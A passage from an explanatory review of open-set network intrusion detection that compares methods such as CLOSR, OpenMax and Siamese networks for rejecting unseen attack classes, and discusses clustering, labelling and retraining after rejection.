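The network converts each flow into a direction, which is a point on the surface of a sphere. The distance *D* between two flows is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. Training pulls benign flows together and pushes attacks to the side of the sphere opposite them:

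loss = average over benign flows of [average D² to other benign flows + average (1 − D)² to known attacks]

No term compares one attack with another, so the network doesn't have to learn what attacks have in common. A flow's anomaly score depends only on its distance from the centre of the benign flows.

However, new attacks don't necessarily fall far from that centre. In a side experiment, Wilkie and colleagues measured distance on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 is a right angle. Benign flows averaged 0.004, known attacks 1.92 and withheld attacks 0.043. That puts the withheld attacks only about 17 degrees from the centre, although the researchers say the result fits their expectation that new attacks would be at right angles to it. The withheld attacks were still further out than most benign flows, which is enough for a good AUROC, but the gap is narrow and a modest change in benign traffic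 could close it.

The extended model, CLOSR, can also name attacks because it repeats the training for every known class. The classes share most of the network, but each has its own final layer and sphere. For example, training moves floods to one side of the flood sphere and everything else to the other, and it does the same with scans on the scan sphere.

The method uses separate spheres because class centres on a shared sphere get closer together as their number grows, which leaves less room between them for unknown flows. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) found evidence of a similar problem in encrypted traffic from three applications withheld from training. Distance-based rejection clearly beat confidence thresholds, but models that spread their known classes further apart tended to be worse at rejecting the new applications, with a correlation of −0.88. Another recent method,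 *RPM-Net Reciprocal Point MLP Network for Unknown Network Security Threat Detection* (2026), also treats each known attack separately and learns a representation of everything outside it.

CLOSR gives a new flow the label of the class whose centre it matches best, unless it rejects the flow as "unknown". It measures the flow's similarity to each centre on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction), then takes a weighted average of the squared similarities. It rejects the flow if this average is low. A known flood might have similarities of −0.9, 0.9 and −0.9 to the benign, flood and scan centres, and the squares average 0.81. For a new attack with similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, the squares average only 0.02, so CLOSR rejects it.

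Squaring removes the minus signs, so an attack with a similarity of −0.9 to all three centres also averages 0.81. The model accepts it even though it is clearly outside every known class. The method therefore depends on new attacks being nearly at right angles to the centres rather than opposite them.

The test used the same data as before, with Heartbleed and SQL injection held out. AUROC here measures how well a method separates unseen classes from known ones. CROSR is a variant of OpenMax whose network also learns to reconstruct its input.

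| Method | AUROC for unseen classes | Accuracy on known classes | False positive rate on known classes |
|--|--|--|--|
| CLOSR | 0.974 | 99.5% | 0.53% |
| Two-stage system | 0.801 | 99.7% | 0.19% |
| CROSR | 0.748 | 99.5% | 0.57% |
| Siamese network | 0.721 | 99.8% | 0.07% |
| OpenMax | 0.720 | 99.6% | 0.47% |
| DOC | 0.570 | 99.6% | 0.49% |

CLOSR is much better at detecting unseen classes. The accuracies are nearly identical, but the Siamese network raised about one-seventh as many false alarms. Wilkie and colleagues point out that a system can use CLOSR only to reject unknown flows and the Siamese network to name the rest. This two-stage system has a better first stage and gets the best figure in both of the first two columns.

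The evidence for CLOSR's lead comes from one dataset and two held-out classes, both probably very small. The training data also included attacks closely related to SQL injection. Withholding two other attack classes from the same dataset gave an AUROC of 0.994, which is encouraging but does not show how the model would perform on other networks. Wilkie and colleagues did not set a threshold, so it is unclear how many new attacks the model would catch at a false alarm rate that a team could handle.

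### After a flow is rejected

A rejected flow isn't necessarily an attack. When Soltani and colleagues withheld one day's benign traffic from training, DOC and OpenMax rejected between 31% and 48% of it as unknown. Their framework therefore groups the rejected flows into clusters, and an expert then decides what each cluster is. It may be a new attack, a known attack that the classifier failed to recognise, a new kind of benign traffic, or a temporary anomaly, such as the rush when students register for courses. The developers then retrain a copy of the model with the new labels, leaving out the temporary anomalies, and switch traffic to the copy when it is ready.

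Clustering was the weak point. Nearly all the clusters for classes in the training data were close to pure, but for new attacks, with the version of DOC trained on stand-ins, the average share of a cluster that belonged to the attack in question ranged from 25% to 55%. An expert who labelled a whole cluster after examining a few of its flows would mislabel many of the others. The network had learned features that separate the known classes, but they separated the new ones much less well.

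Labelling can also be partly automatic. Lian and Guerra-Manzanares start with some hand-labelled examples, let the classifier label the unknown flows it is most confident about, then retrain it on those labels. When a single update added ten new attack types to four known ones, the average F1 score across the classes was 0.886. It was 0.830 when an expert labelled the most uncertain flows instead. When the new types arrived over several updates, the score fell from 0.913 after the first to 0.885 after the last.

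These tests assume that the earlier stages have put all the new attacks in the pool of unknown flows. In practice, the pool would lack some new attacks and would contain known attacks and benign traffic that the system had wrongly rejected. A classifier that labels its own training data could then learn from those mistakes and repeat them.

*FIRCE* (2026) warns that retraining can inherit errors from imperfect labels. It suggests that analysts or language models could propose a name for each group of rejected flows and explain the choice, but leaves this for future work. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (2026) studies how to add new attack classes from a few examples when some labels are wrong. In one set of tests, F1 scores for the new classes ranged from about 84% to 93%, depending on the classifier, its prior training and how the system chose which old examples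 to keep.

*ACORN-IDS* (2026) uses no attack labels. It keeps updating a novelty detector on unlabelled traffic as benign activity and attacks change. It reports an average improvement of 58% in zero-day detection on five datasets over the best earlier method of its kind. But an analyst still has to work out what each new attack is.
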